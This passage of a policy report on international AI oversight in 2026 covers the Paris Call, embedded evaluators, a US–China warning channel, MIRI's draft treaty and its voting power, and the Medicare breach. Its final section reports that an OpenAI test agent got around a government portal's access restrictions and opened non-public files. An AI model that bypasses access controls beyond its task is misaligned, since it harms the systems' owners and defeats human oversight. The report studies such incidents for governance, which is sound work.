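Control over the threshold clause depends on who defines the thresholds and who decides when a model has crossed one. If the secretariat can decide this on its own evidence, it can call a meeting that a powerful member would prefer to avoid. But if the developer's government must first confirm the finding, that government can veto the meeting. Control also depends on whether the body would invite every UN member or only the states with frontier developers.

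Meeting the request for expertise and evaluation in every region would probably cost the most, because it means training people and paying them for years. It is also the part that offers beneficial access to states without their own developers. The declaration does not specify a donor or an amount.

Stubb also deliberately left open whether the body would belong to the UN. He told Politico that he would personally prefer a new agency like the IAEA within the UN system. But SBS reports that Stubb, apparently with President Trump in mind, did not want anyone to reject the idea merely because it came under the UN. Støre said he would be encouraged if the G7, or the G20 under its coming British presidency, took up the matter, because both groups are more focused than the UN.

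Stubb's flexibility removes one easy reason for refusal, but it may not persuade Washington, since Trump objects to global control of AI, whoever runs it. Its drawback is that the founders of a separate body would have to decide whom to admit, whereas a UN body would normally be open to all UN members. The G7 includes neither China nor any African country. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but Norway is not a member, and Finland takes part only through the European Union.

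The signatories had different plans. At the General Assembly, Türkiye proposed a UN convention and Singapore proposed a framework convention, according to Regroup Playbook, and Germany and Singapore wanted mandatory testing and incident reporting. They could all sign the declaration because it did not require them to choose among these plans.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

France had tried a broader text before, at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. About 60 countries signed that statement, but the United States and Britain refused. A British spokesperson complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance. In *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, Parmy Olson judged that it did almost nothing for safety.

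The 2026 Call is more specific and has far fewer signatories. President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty people, in person or by video. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), they included the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, as well as the US treasury secretary. The French list of participants includes no representative of the European Union, which has its own AI law.

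The six signatories are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) takes this list from the Canadian prime minister's office. Global News also counts Japan as a supporter, but the Canadian list does not include it. Libnanews (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

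The number of companies also varies between reports. The Canadian list has ten: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Libnanews refers to seven participating companies, and ABC Color reports that executives of seven companies attended the meeting. Probably seven took part and ten signed. Four research and civil-society organisations also signed: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, notes that Google and Meta did not sign. No Chinese company is on the list.

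The signatories made some promises together and others separately.

| Who | Main commitments |
|---|---|
| All signatories | Build a common framework for evaluating models and managing risks, using the work of the network of AI safety institutes; publish non-sensitive results in a standard format; improve early warnings and incident reports; study a special mechanism for international cooperation |
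| Developers | Disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks; help qualified independent experts to evaluate them; have a means of interrupting a model; strengthen internal oversight |
| Governments | Open confidential channels for whistleblowers; clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders |

The promise to set up whistleblower channels may prove the most useful for a future monitor, because employees may know what a company has not shown inspectors. Each government can also set up these channels on its own, without a new institution.

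The Call has no enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against its content but that it would never work without regulators and people to follow it up. His point about follow-up is the stronger one, because even a voluntary promise has some force if someone regularly publishes who has kept it. The planned public repository could partly do this, since it would show which companies had submitted no results. But a company could still withhold an awkward result by calling it sensitive, and the published accounts of the Call name no one to review that decision.

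### Companies that sign beside states

The companies' signatures have some value because the companies own the models and can carry out most of the promises themselves. Three American companies that build or sell leading models, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, accepted independent evaluation in a text their government had not signed. If one of them refused an evaluator, other signatories could press it to keep its promise.

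But the states that signed have little power over the companies that did. Mistral AI is French and Cohere is Canadian, while most of the others come from countries that did not sign. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) identifies Black Forest Labs as German, Domyn as Italian, Sakana AI as Japanese and Synthesia as British. The governments of those four countries and the United States could turn the promises into law, but none has joined the Call. The US government can also overrule a company's promise, as it briefly did in September when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute.

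Joint signature also blurs the line between making rules and obeying them, because under the Call developers will help write the framework for evaluating their own models. Chemical manufacturers also helped shape the rules for their own inspection, but governments negotiated the treaty and passed the laws. At the G7 lunch in June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine". Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that he added that companies develop the technology and citizens make the rules. On that view, companies should supply evidence and comment on the framework, but governments alone should approve it.

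Macron reported a firmer promise on children's use of AI. Companies were due to sign a charter on the subject the day after the Call. He said they would accept the principle of an audit and certification before a model reaches children, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). Companies may find certification easier to accept for one group of users than for a whole frontier model, where they could lose the entire product if certification were refused.

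### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised a closer form of evaluation. In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, who work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that month that Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same. According to Regroup Playbook, frontier companies have begun to give independent evaluators the same access as staff.

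Such evaluators could watch a model during training and internal use, and see whether the company responds to warnings. An outside institute cannot do this if it only tests the finished model for two weeks before release.

The evaluators' independence depends on who chooses, pays and can dismiss them, and the reports of the pledges do not include this information. If the company does all three, the evaluators are close to being contractors. Even without asking for a favourable report, a company can influence the result by choosing evaluators who share its view of the risks, and evaluators who hope for another contract have a reason to avoid a dispute with it.

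A monitoring body could separate the three powers. It could keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign them to companies, which could object to a few, for instance those who had worked for a competitor. The companies could pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depended on one company's money. A company could ask for an evaluator's removal for leaking secrets, but an outside panel would decide, and a replacement would start in the meantime so that the company couldn't stop an awkward investigation by cancelling the evaluator's pass.

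The evaluators would also need the right to report to someone outside the organization they evaluate. Under a strict confidentiality agreement, an evaluator who discovered a serious danger might be able to tell only the managers who had caused it. The Paris Call's whistleblower channels would help if governments opened them to outside evaluators as well as employees.

Government selection has drawbacks too. The authorities might accept only people with security clearances. A government that wants its companies to win may be as reluctant as they are to choose a thorough evaluator. Nobody has settled what makes an evaluator qualified, either. Regroup Playbook notes that AI auditors, a growing industry, want to measure models against a globally recognised benchmark, which does not exist yet.

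### The Chicago conference of 1944

Regroup Playbook suggests an "ICAO for AI", named after the International Civil Aviation Organization. It argues that AI, like aviation, is already part of daily life, whereas governments tightly restricted nuclear technology from the start. The proposal draws on a wartime conference at which two allies founded a safety body even though they could not agree about money.

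Delegates from more than fifty nations met in Chicago in late 1944 to write rules for peacetime flying. The war had produced long-range aircraft, new airfields and radar, but the prewar agreements on international flights were a patchwork. The United States led in aircraft production and wanted "freedom in the air". Britain feared that American airlines would monopolise the world's routes, so it called for "order in the air", with an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares.

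The conference never really settled this dispute, and countries worked out landing rights and access to each other's markets in bilateral deals. The New York mayor Fiorello La Guardia, an American delegate, joked that "everybody is against bad weather", and the subcommittees did agree on common standards for weather reports, air traffic control and pilots' licences.

ICAO began in April 1947, after enough states had ratified the convention, and joined the UN system later that year. Its standards now fill 19 technical annexes. National regulators implement and enforce these standards, so ICAO needs no inspectors with power over airlines.

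Regroup Playbook would divide AI in the same way. All states would negotiate technical and safety rules together, and would leave export controls and access to computing power to bilateral deals and smaller coalitions. It also proposes copying how aviation handles accidents. Aviation investigators look for causes separately from questions of legal liability, and pilots, airlines and manufacturers can report near misses without fear that the reports will be used against them in court. Regulators still punish gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Shared categories make the reports comparable between countries.

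The newsletter's history is short and written to support its proposal. It has only a couple of sentences on the technical committees, so it is weak evidence that safety rules were easy to agree on. The basic sequence is still useful to AI negotiators, because the conference founded the safety body without waiting for a commercial settlement.

### Can AI safety be separated from commerce?

Some AI safety rules would be fairly easy to separate from commerce. Neither a shared definition of a serious incident nor a rule about which records evaluators should keep gives any country's companies a clear advantage. Protected reporting of near misses might benefit all developers, since each could learn from the others' mistakes. This protection would have to fit with the Paris Call's promise to clarify liability for large-scale harm. One approach, suggested by aviation, is to keep voluntary reports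 out of court but let victims sue using other evidence.

Other rules are harder to separate. A test of an unreleased model can show how far ahead its developer is, whereas a weather report contains nothing about an airline's business. If the test delays the release by three months, the developer may lose its lead. Export controls and computing power are also part of the safety problem, because several verification plans rely on control of advanced chips. A safety body that left chips entirely to bilateral deals would lose one of its main tools.

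Access to models also belongs to both subjects. After the United States barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models in June, the G7 discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners" use such models to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks, Japan Today reports. The partners saw access as a safety measure, while the American government saw the restriction as one.

Enforcement would differ too. An aircraft has to land, and the country where it lands can turn it away if it breaks the rules, whereas a model can reach users over the internet or as a downloaded file. Governments could still forbid banks, hospitals and their own departments from buying a model without an accepted test. That would affect the largest customers, but not someone who runs a copied model at home.

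The Chicago method would therefore suit incident reports, test methods and evaluators' qualifications. It suits capability thresholds much less well, because a threshold matters only if crossing it has consequences, and most of the possible consequences are commercial. The institution in the Finland–Norway declaration would need rules on all of these. Its founders could begin with reports, test methods and qualifications, but they should not expect rules on thresholds to follow automatically.

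### Starting without the United States and China

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, signed both texts. The day before the declaration, he called on France, Canada, the United States and China to work together on safe AI, according to Anews' *Mark Carney urges leading AI powers to join forces* (2026). Macron, by contrast, told a French newspaper that he wants to establish European regulation first and then push the Americans, the Canadians and others to do the same, as Journal du Net reports.

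The case for starting early is that waiting for the United States and China gives them a veto over everyone else's preparations. A small group can agree on incident categories, train evaluators and test models that are already on the market. If either country later changes its mind, perhaps after a serious accident, a working body would be ready. Stubb hopes to build momentum and thinks some guardrails would serve both powers' interests.

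The founders would also have some ways to attract them. The European Union's economy rivals those of the United States and China, as GZERO Media notes, so access to its market is very valuable. American companies need foreign customers, and Macron argued in June that they would lose value if Washington could cut off access at will, according to KSAT. Regroup Playbook reports that nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies also signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development.

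James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis doubts that this is enough. He told GZERO Media that middle powers have to persuade the United States or China to change their minds, which the article says they lack the economic or military weight to do. They also disagree among themselves. That same week, France pressed the EU to lift sanctions on one Russian oligarch, and Luxembourg then demanded the same for another. A threat to keep untested models out of the European market would require much more unity, because European companies would lose access to those models during the dispute.

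Trump also has a reason to stay out that momentum alone will not remove. He told the General Assembly, "Whoever wins Super Intelligence, wins." Global Dispatches reports that Stubb responded to this way of thinking at an event that week, saying it did not matter who won because "we are all screwed". They disagree about the danger itself. A government that expects to win safely will see a monitor as a handicap, however carefully the monitor's founders have designed its board.

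The records of earlier institutions support both sides. China joined the IAEA 27 years after its founding and received a board seat almost immediately. The United States has never joined the International Seabed Authority. The Chicago conference is a poor precedent for starting without the leading country, because the United States led in aircraft production and took part from the start. The conference kept the United States involved by leaving the commercial dispute out of the common rules.

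Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center told GZERO Media that middle powers are more likely to succeed when they focus on a narrow issue and do not confront the great powers directly. A body without the United States and China could run an incident register or a school for evaluators reasonably well, but it could not verify what happens in American and Chinese laboratories. Companies' signatures on the Paris Call do not change that as long as Washington can overrule the companies. Calling such a body a monitor might give the public a false sense of security.

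The founders could at least avoid making it harder for the United States and China to join later. Neither is likely to accept a text that others have already finished, so the founders could write the incident and testing rules now and leave the board, the votes and the thresholds for a later negotiation with both powers. Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 offers one opportunity, since both are members. Prime Minister Andy Burnham intends to make AI a priority of the presidency, according to Libnanews.

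## Control by the United States and China: the bilateral channel and a draft treaty

While the middle powers were collecting signatures, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to a dialogue on AI and a channel for warnings. No other state has a part in either. A draft treaty that four American researchers published in November 2025 is far stricter. It would also begin with these two countries, and it would let them control AI development everywhere.

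### Two texts of one agreement

Xi Jinping paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and each government then published its own list of results. AI is the seventh of eight items in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and the Chinese wording.

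| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warnings | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |

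Both texts are three sentences long, and they agree on the substance. They refer to a "next" exchange because the first had already taken place. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the two sides held the first exchange during their eighth round of trade talks, shortly before the summit. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it.

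The White House said that the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording" but kept writing "artificial intelligence". The American term could cause confusion, because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but an "SI incident" could involve a fairly ordinary model.

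The governments differ more over what the arrangement is for. On 28 September a reporter asked the Chinese spokesman Guo Jiakun whether a bilateral mechanism was enough to govern AI worldwide. He said the United Nations should be the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. Trump rejects global rules altogether. China can therefore treat the dialogue as an addition to the UN's work, while for the United States it is closer to a substitute.

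### A warning that nobody can check

Neither text defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or obliges the other side to answer. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash.

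The texts also contain nothing on verification. Neither government has to open a laboratory to the other, hand over a company's records or share a test result, so a government that receives a warning can check it only through its own intelligence services. Bessent said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That would be useful, but the two governments could do it without giving each other access to any model.

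A hotline can still help without verification. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, considered what would happen if AI agents run by a company in one country got into sensitive infrastructure in the other. The company's government would have to persuade the other that no deliberate attack was under way, and a quick call might prevent retaliation. The call would be more convincing if the government could send the developer's logs of what the agents had done. Washington's demand in October that developers report security incidents could give American officials such material, but neither September text requires them to share it with China.

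Other countries have no right to a warning. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal. If the agents had also affected Chinese systems, China could have expected a warning under the new arrangement, but Australia could not have.

### The exchange due in November

On 10 November Bessent said the two countries were establishing the channel, which suggests it was not yet working. Trump and Xi met nine days later in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026).

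Bessent described the most specific result in a television interview the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he first said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version is much narrower, since many military decisions do not involve starting a major operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains either version, so the evidence for this agreement is one official's account of a conversation.

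The Shenzhen meeting was not a session of the new dialogue. UDN reported that the two governments had confirmed a session for the 27th of the month, their first deadline. It remains unconfirmed whether that session took place.

The dialogue is part of the trade talks, so it also depends on trade relations. The two countries' trade truce runs only until January 2027. On 16 November the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The US Treasury, which leads the AI talks, helped write the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. If the trade talks break down, the officials responsible for AI may stop meeting too. But the link also helps, because it regularly brings AI before senior officials whom the two leaders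 listen to.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow such talks. Chan considered an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### A council of two

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have nevertheless drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* gives an example text with commentary, intended for a time when governments are much more afraid of AI than they are now. The researchers define superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they think it would probably kill everyone if developers built it before they knew how to control it. They concede that there is no political will for their plan and suggest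 reaching it in stages, starting with confidence-building measures.

The draft limits training by the number of calculations a training run uses, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Calculations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report code and data in advance, use only approved methods, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
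| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, so even this older model would exceed the limit. A separate limit of 10²³ calculations would apply to further training of existing models.

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would have to move every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they need about a week for 10²² calculations and two years for 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster would therefore be of little use for a banned training run, although many working together might be useful.

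The states that join form a coalition with only two organs, the Executive Council and the Coalition Technical Body. Unlike the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates, it has no assembly in which every member votes.

The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, sets policy, adopts the budget and approves challenge inspections. It also appoints the technical body's director-general for a four-year term and can recall them. Any new decision needs consensus, so existing decisions stand if the members disagree.

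The technical body tracks chips, checks how their owners use them and proposes changes to the limits. It can order a pause if a monitored training run produces worrying abilities. In an emergency the director-general can tighten the limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Each council member can veto any of the technical body's decisions.

Taken literally, these rules would let China cancel an order to pause a Chinese training run, and the United States do the same for an American one. Each could also block a challenge inspection on its own territory, because the council must approve such inspections by consensus. The MIRI team models these inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose council can stop an inspection only by a large majority. The draft's rule is much closer to the great-power veto that Baruch wanted to abolish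 in 1946.

MIRI's draft treaty relies on other safeguards. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve every monitored run before it began. Each government would also keep gathering its own intelligence, so neither would need the other's permission to discover a violation. Members could then respond with sanctions and, if these failed, disrupt the forbidden project. These safeguards are reasonable for two powers that can watch and punish each other, but a smaller state that suspected one of them would have no comparable protection.

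### What other states would gain and give up

The MIRI team wants nearly every state to join because, if only the United States and China stopped, someone elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. A Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. The team expects other governments to sign once they understand the danger. It would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure, and would use economic sanctions if those incentives were not enough.

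A new member could keep using existing AI models and, under exceptions granted by the technical body, build specialised systems such as self-driving cars and medical tools. Its strongest reason to join might be access to chips, because only members could own or operate AI chips in quantities that might lead to superintelligence. The nuclear treaty makes a similar offer, but this one is harder to refuse because modern economies depend far more on computing than on reactors. Membership would also be cheap, because only the council's members would fund the regular budget.

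In return the new member would:

- ban large training runs, and research that could lead to superintelligence or undermine verification;
- give the technical body a register of its larger chip clusters and update it every 90 days;
- give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips, even within its own borders, and wait for approval;
- show inspectors the code and data for any training run in the middle range.

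For example, a French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector, and France would have no vote on the rules the inspectors applied.

The MIRI team leaves the council's membership to negotiation and suggests adding powerful states and those with special influence over AI development. Because the council decides by consensus, either founder, the United States or China, could presumably keep a candidate out. The council could invite selected states to its debates and show them sensitive information without giving them a vote.

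The founders would give something up too. The United States would lose the chance to extend its lead, and China the chance to overtake it. Each would risk exposing secrets to the other's inspectors.

### Counting power with the Banzhaf index

The Banzhaf index shows how much a voting rule matters. It is the number of times a member turns a losing group into a winning one, divided by the total for all members.

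In a hypothetical five-member council, A has 40 votes, B has 30, and C, D and E have 10 each. A decision needs 67 of the 100 votes. Nine groups can win, and the last column of the table lists the members whose departure would make each group lose.

| Winning group | Votes | Members it cannot lose |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70 | A, B |
| A, B and one small member (three such groups) | 80 | A, B |
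| A, B and two small members (three such groups) | 90 | A, B |
| All five | 100 | A |
| A, C, D and E | 70 | A, C, D, E |

A appears in the last column for all nine groups, B for seven, and C, D and E for one each, making 19 appearances in total. A therefore has 9/19 of the power (47 per cent), B has 7/19 (37 per cent), and each small member has 1/19 (5 per cent).

The same method gives these results for other rules. The last column counts how many of the 32 possible combinations of supporters, from nobody to all five, would pass a decision.

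| Rule | A | B | Each small member | Winning combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 votes | 44% | 20% | 12% | 13 |
| 67 votes | 47% | 37% | 5% | 9 |
| A, B and at least two small members | 29% | 29% | 14% | 4 |
| A and B alone decide | 50% | 50% | 0% | 8 |

Raising the majority from 51 to 67 votes more than halves the power of the small members here, although it sounds like protection for them. A gains a veto because the other members have only 60 votes between them, and a small member's vote affects the result only when all three small members join A against B. Small members have the most power under the third rule, which requires the consent of two of them. Each then has half as much power as a large member, although no small member has a veto.

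The draft's council follows the fourth rule. Other states would have no formal power in it, however many of them joined the coalition.

The index treats every combination as equally likely, but in real politics some are more likely than others. If C, D and E were close allies of A, they would seldom vote against it, and A would have more influence than the index shows. The index is therefore better for comparing rules than for predicting votes.

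### Intelsat and its renegotiation

The satellite organisation Intelsat used weighted votes, and its American member once needed only a few partners to win a vote. Under the interim agreement of August 1964, votes followed each member's expected share of international satellite traffic. The American member began with 61 per cent and Western Europe with 30.5 per cent, while Canada, Japan and Australia shared the rest. New members reduced everyone's share in proportion, but the American share could not fall below 50.6 per cent.

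The American member was the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a company Congress had created in 1962. Telephone companies such as AT&T owned about half of its shares at first. Comsat also managed the satellite system for all the members, most of which sent their state telecommunications agencies to the meetings.

The Europeans had accepted these terms in 1964 only as a temporary arrangement. They had little satellite technology to bargain with and expected to have more later. They disliked that Comsat, as both manager and majority owner, largely supervised itself, and that American manufacturers won most of the contracts. The interim agreement required proposals for permanent rules by January 1969. Negotiations opened in Washington the following month and lasted until May 1971, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973.

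Votes now depended on actual use, and no member could cast more than 40 per cent of them. An important decision needed either at least four board members with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three board members regardless of their votes. With 40 per cent, Comsat could by itself block a decision by the first route but not by the second. Every state also received one vote in a separate assembly. Over the following years, Comsat handed management to Intelsat's own staff.

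The early concentration of control produced quick results, with a first satellite in orbit by April 1965. A drawback was that the Soviet Union stayed out and in 1971 founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik, with its allies.

Intelsat's fixed date for renegotiation is the feature most worth copying. It let weaker members accept poor terms knowing they could renegotiate them later, although the Europeans also had some leverage because a satellite call needs a ground station at both ends. Intelsat's practice of allocating votes by use is less suitable for an AI monitoring body. Heavier use of the satellites benefited every owner, but votes based on computing power would reward states for building up the computing power that the body was meant to restrain.

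A company seat would also be harder to arrange. The United States gave Comsat alone the right to represent it, but the country has several competing AI developers. The companies that asked for American leadership in 2026 did not propose that one of them vote on behalf of the rest.

### Is control by two powers faster?

The MIRI team argues that the treaty will be most responsive if few states have to agree to a change. The Banzhaf example only partly supports this. If each of the five members were as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it, the two-power council would pass a quarter of proposals (8 of the 32 combinations), while a simple majority of 51 votes would pass about 41 per cent. Requiring the consent of two particular members can therefore block more proposals than requiring a simple majority. The two-power council would still pass twice as many proposals as the third rule,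 which also requires the consent of two small members.

This arithmetic does not include the time members spend negotiating. Two delegations can meet at short notice and have fewer interests to reconcile. The United States and China settled the text of their September agreement within days of their first dialogue, whereas the UN took seventeen months to get from the Global Digital Compact to an appointed panel. But the agreement required almost nothing of either country, and nearly two months later the channel's basic details were still unknown.

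Two powers take much longer to agree on serious restrictions. The MIRI team notes that the 1991 START treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, took nine years of intermittent negotiation. The treaty led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, so control by two powers can be thorough once they agree. The evidence suggests that a council of two would act quickly in an emergency that both recognised, but slowly whenever a decision favoured one of them.

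The MIRI team argues that deadlock would leave the existing limits in place because the ban is already in the treaty, and that this is much safer than letting restrictions expire unless everybody renews them. But the draft does not follow this principle for emergency changes, which end after thirty days if either the United States or China objects.

Fixed limits also become weaker as training methods improve. The MIRI team cites an estimate that the number of calculations needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after two years of deadlock, a training run of 10²⁴ calculations could produce a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁴ at the start, which is more than twice what DeepSeek-R1 used. The ban on research should slow this progress, but if it worked badly, a country that wanted looser rules could get them by refusing to update the limits.

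### The states left off the council

The plan depends on countries that would have no vote. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced ones, and South Korean companies supply much of their memory. If these countries refused to cooperate, the technical body would struggle to track new chips. The MIRI team suggests that states with special influence might join the council, and the Netherlands and South Korea seem to fit that description. Offering them seats from the start would be safer than hoping they accept rules they could not vote on.

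Taiwan is outside the nuclear treaty but lets the IAEA inspect its facilities under an agreement with the agency and the United States. The MIRI team proposes a similar arrangement for AI, but the comparison overlooks how much more power China would have on this council. Taiwan would be opening its most valuable industry to a body that China half controls, with a veto and a part in choosing the head of the inspectors. On the IAEA's board, China has one vote among 35.

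For the middle powers, the main objection is legitimacy, because the two states that did most to create the danger would decide what everyone else may build. Non-members would face export controls and possibly action against their projects. The MIRI team answers that the council reflects who already holds power over AI, and that an uncontrolled race could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. The first point explains why the two powers must take part, but not why nobody else should vote. The second is stronger, though it persuades only those who think superintelligence is both close and very dangerous.

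The draft's restrictions might last for decades, and a government that would accept a council of two for a year during an emergency might still refuse it as a permanent arrangement. One compromise would leave emergency limits to the director-general and the two powers but require the consent of several other members before any limit became permanent, when there would be time for a vote. The treaty could also follow Intelsat by setting a date, perhaps five years after entry into force, by which the members had to renegotiate the council.

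## Incidents and access to models in 2026 without an international monitor

On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. On 18 June, while that ban was in force, an agent that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government website. No international body was responsible for investigating either event, so the companies and national governments handled them alone.

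### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had set the agent to research public spending on medicine. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from Australia's national health statistics institute, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked access to some information, the agent got around the restrictions and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

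| Date in Canberra | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files (18 June in the United States) | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
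| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

The direct harm was small. The portal mainly gives researchers aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent did see health statistics and the names of internal files. Reports differ on whether it also broke into three other government websites. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said its visits to those sites appeared entirely normal and involved only public information.

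The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to record the breach and another 29 to email the Australian government, which then took nine days to inform the prime minister's office. A duty to report could not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI discovered the breach only when the July attack on Hugging Face led it to search the records of billions of test and training runs. The 29-day delay is harder to excuse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Marles in early September and did not mention the breach. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later said Altman had not yet heard of it, although others at OpenAI had.

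The government also made mistakes. OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Albanese said investigators would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach in June, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

### No general duty to report

OpenAI and Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that they could choose whether to notify the authorities. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* adds that the United States had no general reporting system for dangerous AI behaviour either, though legislators had introduced a federal bill. California and the European Union already had binding rules for developers of the most capable models, but developers' duties under those rules were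 to Californian or European authorities, so Australia had no right to a warning. It is also doubtful that the rules covered a minor intrusion by an unreleased model.

Nobody tested whether Australian criminal law applied. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. When a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

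Kwon apologised to the inquiry. He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, even with partial information, and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He and Anthropic's representative both said they would welcome a legal duty to report, without which OpenAI's new practice remains voluntary.

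On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review by its own agencies and accepted all of them. It withheld the review itself, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks such incidents, gives the wording of the recommendations in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The agencies want the government to consider compulsory reporting within a time limit, covering misaligned behaviour as well as break-ins by AI agents. They also suggest protecting companies that disclose near misses, and exploring a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

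Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes plans for a regulator that could fine companies for late notification or for refusing independent checks. The Australian AI Safety Institute would test the models. The government intends to introduce a bill in 2027, so the rules do not exist yet, and Albanese would not say whether the June breach would have violated them. The Australian Computer Society, which publishes Information Age, asked where the people to run these tests would come from.

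### What a monitor could have changed for Australia

A monitoring body with voluntary reporting might have saved days or perhaps weeks. OpenAI reported the breach without any legal duty to do so, but Kwon said the company had been trying to work out which standard to apply. The body could have supplied that standard, along with a list of staffed contact points in every member state. An official contact would probably have passed the warning to the prime minister's office in less than nine days. Any estimate of how much sooner OpenAI would have sent the warning is a guess.

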